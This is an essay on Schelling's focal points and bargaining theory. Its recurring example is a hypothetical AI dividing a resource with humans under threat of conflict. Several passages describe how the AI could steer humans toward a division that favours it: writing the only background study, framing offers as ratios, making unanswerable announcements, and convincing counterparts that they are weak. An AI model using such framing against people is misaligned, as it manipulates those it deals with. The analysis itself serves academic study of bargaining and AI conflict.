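# Manufactured focal points: how a stronger bargainer can make its preferred division look like the obvious one

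## What a focal point is and why someone might want to build one

A focal point is an outcome that stands out to all the parties to a decision, so that each expects the others to expect it. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to explain how people who cannot talk to each other can still coordinate and, by extension, why negotiators so often settle on round numbers, equal splits and old boundaries. Some outcomes have this quality of standing out, called salience, before bargaining begins, while others acquire it because one party worked to create it. A party that can make its preferred division look like the obvious one may get that division without threatening anybody. This matters most when one bargainer is a far better strategist than the other, as a future AI might be when it bargains with people.

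### The bargaining range

A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the talks end without a deal. The bargaining range is the set of agreements that both parties prefer to their disagreement payoffs. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of two states that can either split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so a fight is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither should accept less than $30, and in whole dollars every split from $31–$69 to $69–$31 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, suppose state A would win with probability *p*, war would cost the states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the stake, and neither state minds risk. A's share can then be anywhere from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.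 The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, which is what the states save between them by not fighting.

The same reasoning applies to a human side and an AI that must divide 100 units of a resource. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, calculates the value of conflict to each side as its chance of winning multiplied by whatever the fighting leaves intact. Suppose the AI would win four times out of five and conflict would destroy half the resource. Conflict would be worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 units to the AI and 0.2 × 50 = 10 units to the humans. The humans will accept any share above 10, and the AI will let them have any share below 60, because it then keeps more than 40. Both sides therefore do better than conflict if the humans get more than 10 but less than 60 units. That range is 50 units wide, equal to the amount conflict would destroy.

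This set-up assumes that both sides agree on the odds of victory and that each would keep to a deal. Fearon traces wars between rational states mainly to cases where one or both of these assumptions fail. Goldstein thinks both are especially likely to fail between humans and AIs, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and may grow quickly after a deal is signed. But even when both assumptions hold, the two sides still have to agree on one number between 10 and 60.

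### Why calculation alone does not choose

Suppose the talks have reached a human share of 35. The AI might hold out for 30, because the humans would rather have 30 than the 10 that conflict leaves them. The humans might hold out for 45 by the same logic, because the AI would rather have 55 than the 40 it gets from conflict. Both sides know all of this. How hard each should push depends on what it expects the other to accept, which in turn depends on how hard a push the other expects. Schelling concluded that the range contains "no resting place", because at any point in it at least one party would have accepted less to save the deal, and the other party knows it.

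In game theory, an equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains why theorists treat equilibria as the only candidates for a prediction. If everyone believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one party would do better by departing from it, so the forecast would be wrong. This argument is enough to predict what rational players will do when a game has only one equilibrium, but it doesn't show which equilibrium they will reach when there are several.

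Bargaining has many equilibria. Suppose the humans and the AI each write down a share for the humans, without talking. If the numbers match, they become the deal. If they don't, the result is conflict, which gives the humans 10 and the AI 40. When both expect 35, neither gains by writing a different number, because the humans would fall from 35 to 10 and the AI from 65 to 40. The same is true of every number from 10 to 60, which makes 51 equilibria in whole units. It isn't true of 70, because the AI would get 30 by matching and 40 by refusing. Conflict can also be an equilibrium. If the humans insist on 70 and the AI insists on leaving them 5, neither gains by giving way alone.

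A looser procedure does not help. In the Nash demand game, a standard model, each side names a demand and gets it if the two demands total no more than the stake. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, show that every efficient division within the range is also an equilibrium of this game, as is both sides demanding too much.

Theorists have tried to narrow down the possible equilibria with further assumptions. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for a rule that would pick out one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. When two bargainers divide a fixed sum, their criterion gives each side its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains, and the best-known axiomatic solutions agree if the bargainers are risk-neutral. In the example, the humans get 35. As Myerson recounts it, Schelling replied that any theorist could regard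 such a rule as self-enforcing once everyone accepted it. On this view, a theory of the right answer can itself make an answer stand out. Players would write 35 if they had all read Harsanyi and Selten, but would write a different number if they had all read a rival theory that recommended it.

### How expectations meet

Schelling thought that people solve such problems by looking for an outcome that each can expect the other to think of. He asked an informal sample of people in New Haven, Connecticut, to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City. Neither person had been told where to meet, and the two had no earlier understanding and no way to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When he asked them to guess the hour as well, almost all said noon.

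Any other spot would have worked as well if both people had gone there. The booth's only advantage was that each person could expect the other to think of it, and to expect the same in return. Schelling acknowledged that the answer might reflect where his respondents lived. What stands out depends on the person, and people from another city might have met somewhere else or failed to meet.

*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reports that later experimenters widely replicated these early results for puzzles in which the parties want the same thing. Bargainers want different things, but like the strangers in New York, each loses by choosing a favourite option that the other doesn't choose. According to Myerson, anything in a game's surroundings or history that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, which gives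 them good reason to play it.

### Three obvious answers to one problem

In the 100-unit example, at least three simple rules have some claim to be the obvious one.

| Rule | Human share | AI share | Humans' gain over conflict | AI's gain over conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Equal gains over conflict | 10 + (100 − 10 − 40) ÷ 2 = 35 | 65 | 25 | 25 |
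| Shares proportional to conflict payoffs | 100 × 10 ÷ (10 + 40) = 20 | 80 | 10 | 40 |

Each of these is a reasonable choice. When Schelling asked 40 people to claim part of $100 without talking to their partner, with both getting nothing if their claims totalled more than $100, 36 claimed $50. Theorists tend to favour equal gains. In *Learning Bargaining Conventions*, Vanderschraaf (2018) modelled agents who learn from repeated bargains and found that they can come to treat both equal shares and equal gains as focal, with equal gains tending to prevail where the two differ. He also suggests that focal points help to explain why so many people accept Aristotle's principle of proportionality, which says that shares should follow worth. That principle doesn't specify how to measure worth. Measuring it by how well each side would do in a fight is one option among many, and it suits the AI.

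All three answers lie inside the range, so all three are equilibria of the matching game. The last two columns show what each side would lose by writing a different number. A human negotiator who thinks 20 is outrageous still does better to write 20 than 50 if the AI is going to write 20. Likewise, if the human is going to write 50, the AI would rather have 65 or 80, but writing either division that gives it those amounts would leave it with 40 because the answers wouldn't match.

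So 30 units depend on which rule both sides think of first. Under equal shares the humans take four-fifths of the 50 units that peace saves, and under the proportional rule the AI takes four-fifths. The rules give different answers only because the two sides' conflict payoffs differ. If conflict left each side with 25, every rule would give 50, and a party that wanted some other number would need a cue from outside the payoffs, such as the order of the options on a page or the terms of an old treaty. Isoni and colleagues call focal points that rely on such cues label-based, where a label is a feature of an option or a player that doesn't affect anyone's payoff. They also caution that an equal split, which is a payoff-based focal point, is weak evidence that each side chose it because it expected the other to, since someone who settles on 50 may simply like equality.

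### Building one

A natural focal point is one that no party to the bargain created for the purpose, such as a river or an equal split. Goldstein quotes a later remark of Schelling's that armies mostly recognise, rather than invent, the limits they keep to in war. A manufactured focal point is one that a party made salient because it favours that party.

A bargainer can manufacture a focal point without a new rule, by choosing how the division is described. Suppose the AI prepares the only background study that both sides will read. The study tabulates what each would keep after a conflict, and every draft offer expresses the shares as a ratio. When the talks open, a split of 1 to 4 seems to follow from the figures, and both sides are already thinking of 20. The humans could promote 50 in the same way, by describing the parties as equal partners from the first letter onwards. Schelling suggested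 that skill in bargaining may lie in setting the stage like this before the formal talks begin.

The stronger party here is the bargainer with more skill at shaping what both sides expect. In the example the AI also has the better disagreement payoff, 40 against 10, but that is a separate advantage. A better disagreement payoff shifts one end of the range and changes what some of the rules recommend, while skill at shaping expectations changes which rule the parties use without moving the range. Under the equal-gains rule, the AI would have to raise its disagreement payoff from 40 to 70 to bring the weaker party's share down from 35 to 20. Drawing attention to the proportional rule gets the AI the same 80 units with a disagreement payoff of 40.

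Evidence also suggests that people take less advantage of a good fallback than theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, varied the disagreement payoffs of laboratory bargainers and found that they responded only about half as much as predicted. Under the equal-gains formula, the humans should lose 5 units when the AI's conflict payoff rises by 10; at the laboratory rate, they would lose about 2.5. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) give focal points and a preference for fairness as two plausible reasons, and both may contribute. If focal points are part of the explanation, a party could gain by influencing them without changing its fallback.

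The range still limits what a builder can achieve. Preparation can't make a human share of 5 stable, because the humans get 10 by refusing. A builder also has little to gain when one side has an overwhelming advantage in conflict. If the AI would win 99 times in 100 and conflict would destroy only 2 of the 100 units, the range would run from about 1 to about 3, and it would hardly matter which number in it looked obvious. Goldstein confines his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power widens.

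Where the range is wide, it is unclear whether the stronger side can choose which answer looks obvious, and what such a focal point is worth to the weaker side. Isoni and colleagues listed the strategic steering of bargains towards favourable cues as a topic for future research. Goldstein argues that humans and AIs may have few focal points in common to begin with. With the focal point at 20, the AI stands to lose 40 units by demanding more, but only while both sides expect 20. A party that can create that expectation may also be able to replace it.

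## Schelling's argument that bargaining skill lies in setting the stage

Schelling arrived at his claim about stage-setting by studying people who cannot talk to each other, because the outcome of an ordinary negotiation is hard to interpret. If two people argue for an hour and then split $100 evenly, they may think an even split is fair, they may be equally matched, or each may have realized that the other would expect it. When people arrive at the same split without talking, neither can have worn the other down, so an observer can see how much shared expectations help them agree.

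### Why talks also need expectations to meet

In one of Schelling's puzzles, two parachutists land in unfamiliar country with identical maps. Neither knows where the other landed, and they have to find each other quickly. On one version of the map, seven of eight respondents chose the bridge. On another, which showed a single house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and would have met there. The four who chose crossroads each chose a different one. A conspicuous place is of little use as a meeting point if the map shows several others of the same kind.

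Now suppose both parachutists hate walking. With radios, each would argue for a spot close to where he landed. Without them, each can still think of only one place where the other is likely to go, so both walk to the bridge, and whoever landed nearer to it has the shorter walk. The one who landed further away may resent this but cannot propose anywhere else.

Schelling argued that even if the two people had radios and could name any spot on the map, speech alone would not give a bargaining range the resting place it lacks. A party stops pressing only when it expects the other side to retreat no further, and it expects that only if it thinks the other side also expects to hold there. Talking gives the two people more ways to reach this shared expectation, but they still have to reach it. A division that differs in kind from its neighbours helps them do so. Someone who holds out at 50 per cent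 can ask where else the two would settle, an argument that is not available at 47 per cent. This is why Schelling also treated focal points as stopping places.

Schelling thought ordinary bargains supported this. A car salesman who works out a rock-bottom price of $2,507.63 can expect to lose the $7.63. Negotiators who spend a long time on complicated cost-sharing formulas often end with equal shares, or with shares proportional to one familiar figure such as national product. Within a few years of the Second World War, a number of Middle Eastern oil-royalty agreements had converged on 50–50. These anecdotes are weak evidence by themselves, because the parties may have had other reasons to like a simple number. Schelling conceded that neither the anecdotes nor the puzzles would have been enough alone, and rested his case on the two kinds of evidence agreeing. He also expected obvious outcomes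 to have less influence once people could talk.

### How an obvious outcome confers power

Schelling thought that an obvious outcome could itself give one side bargaining power, and two of his questionnaire games support this view. If the obvious outcome only reflected who was stronger to begin with, as a sceptic might hold, a party would gain nothing by making an outcome stand out.

In the first, two players silently pick a side of a coin and win money only if their picks match. Two heads pay $3 to A and $2 to B, while two tails pay $2 to A and $3 to B. Apart from the names of the two sides, the players' positions are mirror images. Yet 16 of 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's. If these people were paired at random, A would win $1.66 on average, against $1.25 if everybody had tossed a coin. B would win $1.25, the same as from coin-tossing to the nearest cent.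 The habit of putting heads first gave A practically all the benefit of their better coordination. B would still have done worse by choosing tails, which paid an average of $0.82 against those A's, while heads paid $1.45. For this reason Schelling argued that rational players should use such details, even though they have no place in a table of payoffs.

The second game concerns a tax. A earns $100 a year and B earns $150, and together they owe $25. Each writes down a contribution without consulting the other. If the two contributions cover the bill, each pays what he wrote; if they fall short, each pays the full $25. The incomes play no part in these rules, so in money terms both players have the same choices and the same penalty for disagreement, and neither has the stronger bargaining position. But 7 of 10 people in A's position and 5 of 6 in B's chose to split the bill in proportion to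 income, with A paying $10 and B paying $15. Under that split B pays $2.50 more than the $12.50 an even split would require, even though A has made no threat and has no better fallback.

### Where the skill goes

Schelling concluded that when a situation already points to one outcome, negotiators' skill takes effect before they reach the table, through "the ability to set the stage" so that a favourable outcome becomes the prominent one. His example is a committee that has to divide some costs. Its terms of reference may use the word "dues" or the word "taxes". Its staff may prepare figures on national income or on the balance of payments. Some members may have taken part in an earlier negotiation, whose result will be in everybody's mind. Somebody may put two issues on one agenda, which draws attention to whatever they have in common. None of these choices looks like a demand, and they have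 had much of their effect by the time anybody names a figure.

He did not explain what difference the two words would make, but the tax game suggests an answer. Members of a club usually pay the same dues, whereas people expect taxes to rise with income. Two countries with the incomes in that game would probably start bargaining from $12.50 each if the committee talked about dues, and from $10 and $15 if it talked about taxes, so the richer country should want the word "dues" in the terms of reference.

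Real cases are harder to interpret. The United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, which aided countries devastated by the Second World War, considered many different formulas for its members' contributions and ended with 1 per cent of gross national product. The United States had wanted that formula, so American influence may explain the result, in which case the roundness of the number contributed little. But the United States may also have got its way partly because it had backed the simplest formula available. Schelling remarked that the American preference perhaps strengthened the example as much as it weakened it.

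Setting the stage is a narrower skill than what people usually mean by bargaining skill. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) had argued that intelligence, debating ability, wealth and strength do not always help. A sophisticated negotiator, for example, may struggle to seem as stubborn as one who really is. The tactic Schelling analysed there was commitment. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, including the lost bet, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

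The bet works by changing the buyer's payoffs, whereas stage-setting leaves all payoffs unchanged. The bet is also risky, because there is no deal if the seller has made a similar bet on $19,000. Two parties who promote rival descriptions of a problem may confuse each other, but neither has made it costly to accept the other's number. Stage-setting also rewards sophistication in a way that commitment may not, because a party has to foresee what someone else will find obvious.

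Schelling suggested in a footnote that a negotiator who has lost the contest over how to describe the problem can still use confusion, by finding several definitions for every term and adding noise until the original signal no longer stands out. He tried this on the tax game by adding details of family size, spending habits and other matters. Most respondents in both positions then went back to an equal split, which saved the high earner $2.50 at the low earner's expense.

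Once the clutter made respondents lose sight of the finer signal, they still had equality as a cruder one, so their answers were not random. A party therefore benefits from adding clutter only if it prefers the division that the remaining signal suggests. In the example of an AI and humans dividing 100 units, the humans would gain, and the AI would not, if clutter moved attention from the proportional rule, which gives the humans 20, to equal shares, which give them 50.

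### Proposals that nobody can answer

The letter game comes closest to showing a focal point made by one of the players. Two people must each pick one of five letters, and they win prizes only if they pick the same letter. Each person sees only his own prizes.

| Letter | Proposer's prize | Recipient's prize |
|---|---|---|
| K | $4 | $3 |
| G | $3 | $1 |
| W | $1 | $4 |
| L | $2 | $5 |
| R | $5 | $2 |

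The proposer suggests the letter R. Before the recipient can reply, a master of ceremonies says that the rules forbid communication and that any more of it will disqualify them both. Five of eight proposers and eight of nine recipients then chose R. The proposers' choices are weak evidence that the suggestion mattered, since R was also their most valuable letter. The recipients' choices are much stronger evidence, because three of the other four letters would have paid them more, and if nine people picked letters at random, eight or more would choose R only about twice in 100,000 tries. K would have given the two players $4 and $3, but neither knew enough to find this compromise. Schelling thought both would still have reason to choose R if the master of ceremonies then swapped their prizes, because nobody had suggested anything else.

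A proposal that cannot be answered is so effective that a bargainer may want to be unable to hear a reply. Suppose one parachutist has a radio that can send but not receive. This person announces a position, explains the problem with the radio, and promises to wait there. The other parachutist cannot make a counteroffer, because it would not be heard, and has to walk the whole way. This case was hypothetical, but Schelling tested a similar one in which A knew where B was and B did not know where A was. Most people in B's position stayed put, and nearly everyone in A's walked to them. He noted that someone who foresees such an advantage may refuse to agree on a meeting place beforehand, or may even want to destroy the means of communication.

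The proposal need not be serious. Suppose that, shortly before the plane fails, one passenger remarks idly that to meet anybody down there he would head for the highest hill. The other thinks this is stupid, since climbing hurts his legs, but once they have jumped he will probably go to the hill anyway. Objecting would only have shown that he heard the remark. To weaken it, he would have had to name a different place. A party facing a stronger bargainer could likewise answer an unwelcome opening with a specific alternative. The letter game ruled that out, but in ordinary talks the recipient could have replied with L. A proposer who wants the proposal to go unanswered therefore needs a deadline, or something else that prevents a rival proposal from appearing in time.

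An outsider can also supply the signal. In the lost-money game, one player loses $16 and the other finds it, and the house will keep the money if they can't agree. The owner offers a $2 reward and the finder demands half. The house stops the argument and tells each to write down a final claim. A respected mediator then suggests to each of them separately that the owner get $11 and the finder $5. All 8 owners and all 7 finders followed the suggestion.

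Schelling credited this unanimity to the mediator, whose suggestion he considered the only signal available once an even split had lost its appeal. But $5 is also halfway between the $2 offer and the $8 demand, and he had himself noted that people often settle by splitting the difference. The result therefore does not show that the players would have agreed on any number the mediator suggested. A suggestion of $3 or $7 would have tested this better. Schelling also argued that players dividing a map with too many landmarks might have to accept a referee's line, even one that heavily favoured one of them, but he reported no trial of this.

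### Outsmarting, inventing and recognising

Two of Schelling's own remarks seem to count against his argument about stage-setting. He observed that in all his silent games neither rival can gain by outsmarting the other, because each loses unless he does exactly what the other expects. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he discussed limits that enemies observe in war without signing anything, such as stopping at a river or not using poison gas. He wrote of most of these limits, in a passage that Goldstein quotes, that "we don't make them or invent them, but only recognize them".

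The remark about outsmarting applies to players who already face a fixed set of cues. A player answering the tax question gains nothing by writing $5 when the other expects him to write $10, since both will then pay $25. But whoever wrote the question decided whether to mention incomes, and that decision shifted $2.50 of the tax from one player to the other. The questionnaires were written by an economist with no stake in the outcome, whereas a party that sets the stage chooses the cues and then also plays the game. It even benefits from the rule against outsmarting, because a cleverer opponent who arrives later cannot escape the cues either.

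The 1966 passage is harder to reconcile with stage-setting, because it implies that limits work best when nobody has invented them for the occasion. *Arms and Influence* explains that in the Korean War, both sides could simply accept the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China, whereas somebody would have had to propose a line a few miles north or south of it. When one side proposes a line, the other has reason to ask whom it favors.

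Setting the stage seldom requires invention, however. It usually means selecting one of several familiar features and putting it where both sides will look. An official who writes "dues" into the terms of reference draws attention to equal payments, and an AI that fills a background study with conflict payoffs draws attention to proportional shares. Both sides must be able to recognise the feature, or it can't coordinate them. When several features meet that condition, the party setting the stage has a good deal of freedom in choosing among them.

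War also gives the parties few chances to set the stage. Members of a committee read the same documents for months, but enemies communicate largely through their actions, so only bold and simple proposals get across. Schelling still thought that governments could create limits in advance, though not easily, and he considered how a government might weaken one. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post of excerpts from the 1966 chapter, includes his example. If the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons whenever it found them expedient, he argued, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without a military need, because people would then have stopped expecting restraint. He was not recommending this. The example implies that a party can change a natural focal point if it is willing to accept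 the consequences of setting the precedent.

Goldstein uses the 1966 passage to warn that humans and AIs may have few shared limits to recognise, but he also proposes creating some. One proposal, borrowed from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a list pairing each human city with a particular computing cluster, so that both sides know in advance what the AIs would lose by attacking the city. The list would be openly artificial. Its value would depend on whether the AIs expected humans to keep to it and thought humans expected the same of them.

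### What the questionnaires cannot show

Schelling held that nobody can deduce from payoffs alone what people will find obvious, so this part of game theory has to rely on evidence. His own evidence came from what he called an unscientific sample. In *Thomas Schelling*, a 2005 interview by Steelman, he recalled that many of the responses to the New York puzzle came from students in the 1950s, when he taught at Yale. Most of the region's students then attended men's or women's colleges, and couples met at the information desk in Grand Central Station because all their trains went there. When he later asked students the same question, they almost never gave that answer. One generation's answers are a poor guide to anyone else's, so a party that hopes to create a focal point has to know what its particular counterpart will notice.

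The small samples weaken some results more than others. Random guessing cannot plausibly explain why 8 of 9 recipients chose R. The 5 of 6 high earners who wrote $15 are weaker support for a general claim, and for the cluttered version of the tax game Schelling gave only the most common answer, without a count. We also can't tell from the figures why people answered as they did. Someone who wrote $15 may have expected the other player to write $10, or believed that people with higher incomes should pay more regardless of what anyone expects. Mentioning incomes encourages both thoughts. Later controlled experiments separate some of these influences.

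The questionnaires also gave respondents no way to object, delay or make a counteroffer, so the step from silent games to real talks remains an argument from analogy. In nearly every game the cue came from custom, a map or a neutral third party. Only the nine recipients in the letter game faced a cue from an opponent with a stake in the outcome, and they could not reply. A negotiator who notices that the other side chose the word "dues" to save money may discount it, or may insist on "taxes" out of irritation.

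## Formal models of proposals, agendas and descriptions

The proposer in Schelling's letter game had two advantages. The rules allowed no reply, and both players knew that R was the only letter anyone had mentioned. Economists have modeled these two kinds of power separately. The first comes from rules that let one party decide what the other may accept or refuse, and the second works only through what each side expects.

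One way to tell whether a proposal is backed by a rule or only by expectations is to consider what happens if the weaker party ignores it. If a rule backs the proposal, ignoring it leaves the weaker party worse off whatever anyone expects, but if only expectations back it, the weaker party loses nothing as long as the other side ignores it too.

### Taking turns to propose

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. One makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next one. They can go on for as long as they like, but both lose by waiting. In the simplest version, a slice worth 1 today is worth *d* if it comes a round later, where *d* is between 0 and 1 and is the same for both players.

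Let *x* be the share that a proposer gets in equilibrium. A responder who rejects an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and then gets *x*, which is worth *dx* today. The responder will therefore accept *dx* and refuse anything less, so the proposer offers *dx* and keeps 1 − *dx*. The proposer's share is *x* by definition, so *x* = 1 − *dx*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + *d*). The responder gets *d*/(1 + *d*).

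If half the value disappears between rounds (*d* = 0.5), the proposer gets two-thirds of the pie. The proposer gets 52.6 per cent at *d* = 0.9 and only 50.25 per cent at *d* = 0.99. When offers come faster, the pie loses less value between them, so *d* moves towards 1 and the division towards one half. Going first is therefore valuable only if the responder loses a lot by waiting to reply.

A difference in patience matters much more than who proposes first. When the players' discount factors differ, the first proposer gets a share of (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>), where *d*<sub>1</sub> is the proposer's factor and *d*<sub>2</sub> the responder's. A player with a factor of 0.99 who faces one with 0.96 gets 81 per cent by going first and 80 per cent by going second. Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for each round instead of discounting. In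 that case, the first proposer takes the whole pie if their cost is even slightly lower.

The same formula applies to the AI and the humans dividing 100 units if each rejected offer carries some risk that the talks collapse into conflict. They then bargain over the 50 units that peace saves, and *d* becomes the chance that the talks survive a rejection. With a 10 per cent risk of collapse, the humans get 36.3 units if they propose first and 33.7 if the AI does. With a 1 per cent risk, the figures are 35.1 and 34.9. Proposing first therefore gains a side less than 3 units in either case, while the AI would need to gain 15 to bring the humans from 35 down to 20.

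A focal point has no role in this game because there is only one equilibrium. The assumption that neither side believes a threat the other would not carry out rules out the rest. For example, the AI may announce that it will never leave the humans more than 20. But if the humans offer to keep 36 on their turn, the AI does better to accept than to risk a collapse, and the humans know this. The single equilibrium also requires that each side knows how much the other loses by waiting, and that neither can do anything between offers except wait.

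The last condition often fails in practice. *Perfect equilibria in a negotiation model* adds a game that the parties play in every period without a deal, as a union and an employer might during a dispute. Some of these negotiations still have a single equilibrium with immediate agreement, but others have many equilibria. Two sides that can harass each other between offers may therefore still need a focal point.

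The first mover's advantage also depends on what the responder can do before hearing the offer. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players publicly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the number of possible rounds grows and the cost shrinks towards zero, the players swap the shares they would get in Rubinstein's model. At *d* = 0.5 the first proposer gets one-third instead of two-thirds, because once the responder is committed to a share, the proposer has to settle for the rest.

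### Choosing what comes to a vote

Agenda control, the power to decide which options the parties consider and in what order, can give a bargainer a much larger advantage than moving first. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who puts a single proposal to voters. If the voters reject it, the status quo remains.

Suppose the question is how much to spend on schools. The deciding voter's ideal is 5, the status quo is 2 and the official's ideal is 10. The voter dislikes spending above 5 as much as spending the same distance below it. Since the status quo is 3 units below the voter's ideal, the voter will accept any increase up to 8, which is 3 units above it. The official proposes 8 and gets it, or proposes slightly less if the voter will only accept something better than the status quo.

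| Status quo | What the voter would accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| 5 | only 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 |

When the status quo is below 5, each unit it drops makes it worse for the voter and gets the official one more unit, until the official reaches 10. At a status quo of 7, the official would like more but cannot get it, so the official leaves the matter off the agenda. In the original example, the voter ends up 3 units from their ideal whether the proposal passes or fails, so the official captures the entire benefit of agreement.

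The result depends on a ban on amendments, because the voter would prefer 5 to every alternative if anyone could propose it. The voter must also believe that a rejection will result in 2. An official who could return next month with a proposal of 6 would have trouble winning approval for 8 today. The official therefore gains from being unable to make another proposal, just as the parachutist gained from having a radio that could not receive.

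Oregon's school levy votes provided a test of the status quo's role. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's operating levy, its spending fell back to a level that was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this change sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

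If the rules let the AI make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, it could offer the humans 11 of the 100 units, because they would get only 10 if they refused. That is much worse for them than 20, and the division would not have to look obvious to anybody. But the AI would need a way to stop the humans from making their own offer, and the example doesn't give it one.

### When people cannot see who is weak

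Even power that comes from the rules works only if people can recognise it. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes three legislators who divide a dollar by majority vote. Alice makes the first proposal, Bob the second and Carol the third. Suppose that if all three proposals fail, Alice gets 20 cents, Bob 30 and Carol 50.

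Carol is in the worst position, although she looks strong. In the third round she would buy Alice's vote for 20 cents and keep 80, leaving Bob with nothing. Bob can foresee this, so in the second round he would also buy Alice's vote for 20 cents, leaving Carol with nothing. Carol therefore does no worse by accepting nothing in the first round, and Alice can take the whole dollar.

Agranov and colleagues had students play games of this kind with one, two or three rounds. In one-round games at the California Institute of Technology, proposers who offered a deal to a single weak partner kept 77 per cent on average. In three-round games they kept just over half, and 62 per cent of these offers were equal splits between the two partners. At the University of California, Irvine, where students have lower average mathematics scores, equal splits made up 90 per cent of these offers in three-round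 games with a known order of proposers.

Given how the other players voted, the proposers' offers to weak partners were nearly the best available, because many players did not see that they were weak and gave more weight to fairness as the game became more complicated. A bargainer that can reason through many rounds therefore gains less from doing so if its counterpart cannot follow the reasoning. It might do better to shape expectations by convincing the counterpart that its own position is weak.

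### An announcement that nobody enforces

Myerson uses a dispute over property to show how words alone can decide who gets what. Two people come across an asset worth 9, and each must either claim it or defer. If only one claims, that person gets 9 and the other gets nothing. If both claim, they fight and each loses 1. If both defer, neither gets anything. In one equilibrium the first person claims and the second defers, and in another the roles are reversed. In a third, each claims with probability 0.9, and the losses from fighting cancel the gains, so both get 0 on average.

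The two ask a mutual friend to decide. The friend tosses a coin and announces that the first person should claim. The second person now expects the first to claim, and would lose 1 by contesting the claim. The first expects the second not to contest it, and would give up 9 by deferring. Both do as the friend said, although the friend cannot punish anyone and the second person would have preferred the coin to land the other way.

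The announcement works only if it describes an equilibrium. If the friend had told both players to defer, each would have gained 9 by disobeying. The players must also agree on who has jurisdiction and when the decision is final. The loser would like another toss or a ruling from someone more important, and the friend's announcement won't settle the matter if both players think a village leader may overrule it. Myerson suggests this is one reason societies have consulted oracles, because there is no higher authority and by custom nobody may ask the same question twice.

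The arbitrator here need not be neutral. Myerson points out that whoever has the power to say who owns what can profit from it, though people may recognise an arbitrator only while he keeps to certain standards. In his notes on Schelling's book, Myerson retells Herodotus's story of Deioces, a Mede who wanted power and therefore judged disputes very fairly. When everybody had come to depend on his rulings, he refused to give any more. Robbery increased, and the Medes made him king. So a party that hopes to profit from its announcements later may have good reason to make fair ones first.

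Suppose there is no friend, and the first person simply says, "I will claim it." If the second believes this, deferring is the best reply, and claiming is then the best choice for the first. The announcement therefore meets the equilibrium condition, as the friend's did. But it doesn't settle the matter, because the second person can make the same announcement with equal logic. If both speak, it is again unclear who will claim and who will defer. An interested party's announcement can select an equilibrium when something gives it priority over the other party's, such as a custom that favours whoever speaks first, a deadline that prevents a reply, or a reputation like that of Deioces.

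The same holds when the humans and the AI each write down a number. An announcement can be self-fulfilling if the AI announces 20 or the humans announce 50, but not if either announces 5, which is outside the bargaining range. We can't work out from theory alone how often people follow an announcement that favours the speaker, although experimenters have tested recommended play in the laboratory.

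### How a description creates an option

The models so far assume that the players agree on what the options are. The economist Michael Bacharach dropped this assumption in his variable frame theory. A frame is the set of features under which a player sees and describes the options. Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997), in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*, treat the players as rational but say that what they happen to notice determines which game they play.

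Bacharach and Stahl (1997), in *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory*, illustrate this with bottles. Take five of them, of which one is a slender hock bottle and four are claret bottles that look alike. Two people each choose a bottle in private and win 1 if they choose the same one. A person who does not notice the shapes can only pick a bottle at random. A person who does notice them can also choose the hock bottle, or pick at random among the clarets. The expected winnings are:

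| | Other chooses the hock | Other picks a claret | Other picks any bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the hock | 1 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Pick a claret | 0 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Pick any bottle | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Each matching pair of options is an equilibrium. The theory selects the hock bottle by payoff dominance, the rule that rational players discard an equilibrium if another is better for everybody. If the bottles also have five different colours, players would also win 1 by both choosing the red one, or both choosing the blue one. A second rule excludes these equilibria because each colour occurs only once, so nobody has a reason to prefer red to blue, whereas shape still singles out the hock bottle.

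A player also cannot allow for a frame richer than her own, since wondering whether the other person has noticed the shapes means that she has noticed them herself. So when one party notices more than the other, the party with the poorer frame does not know that it is missing anything.

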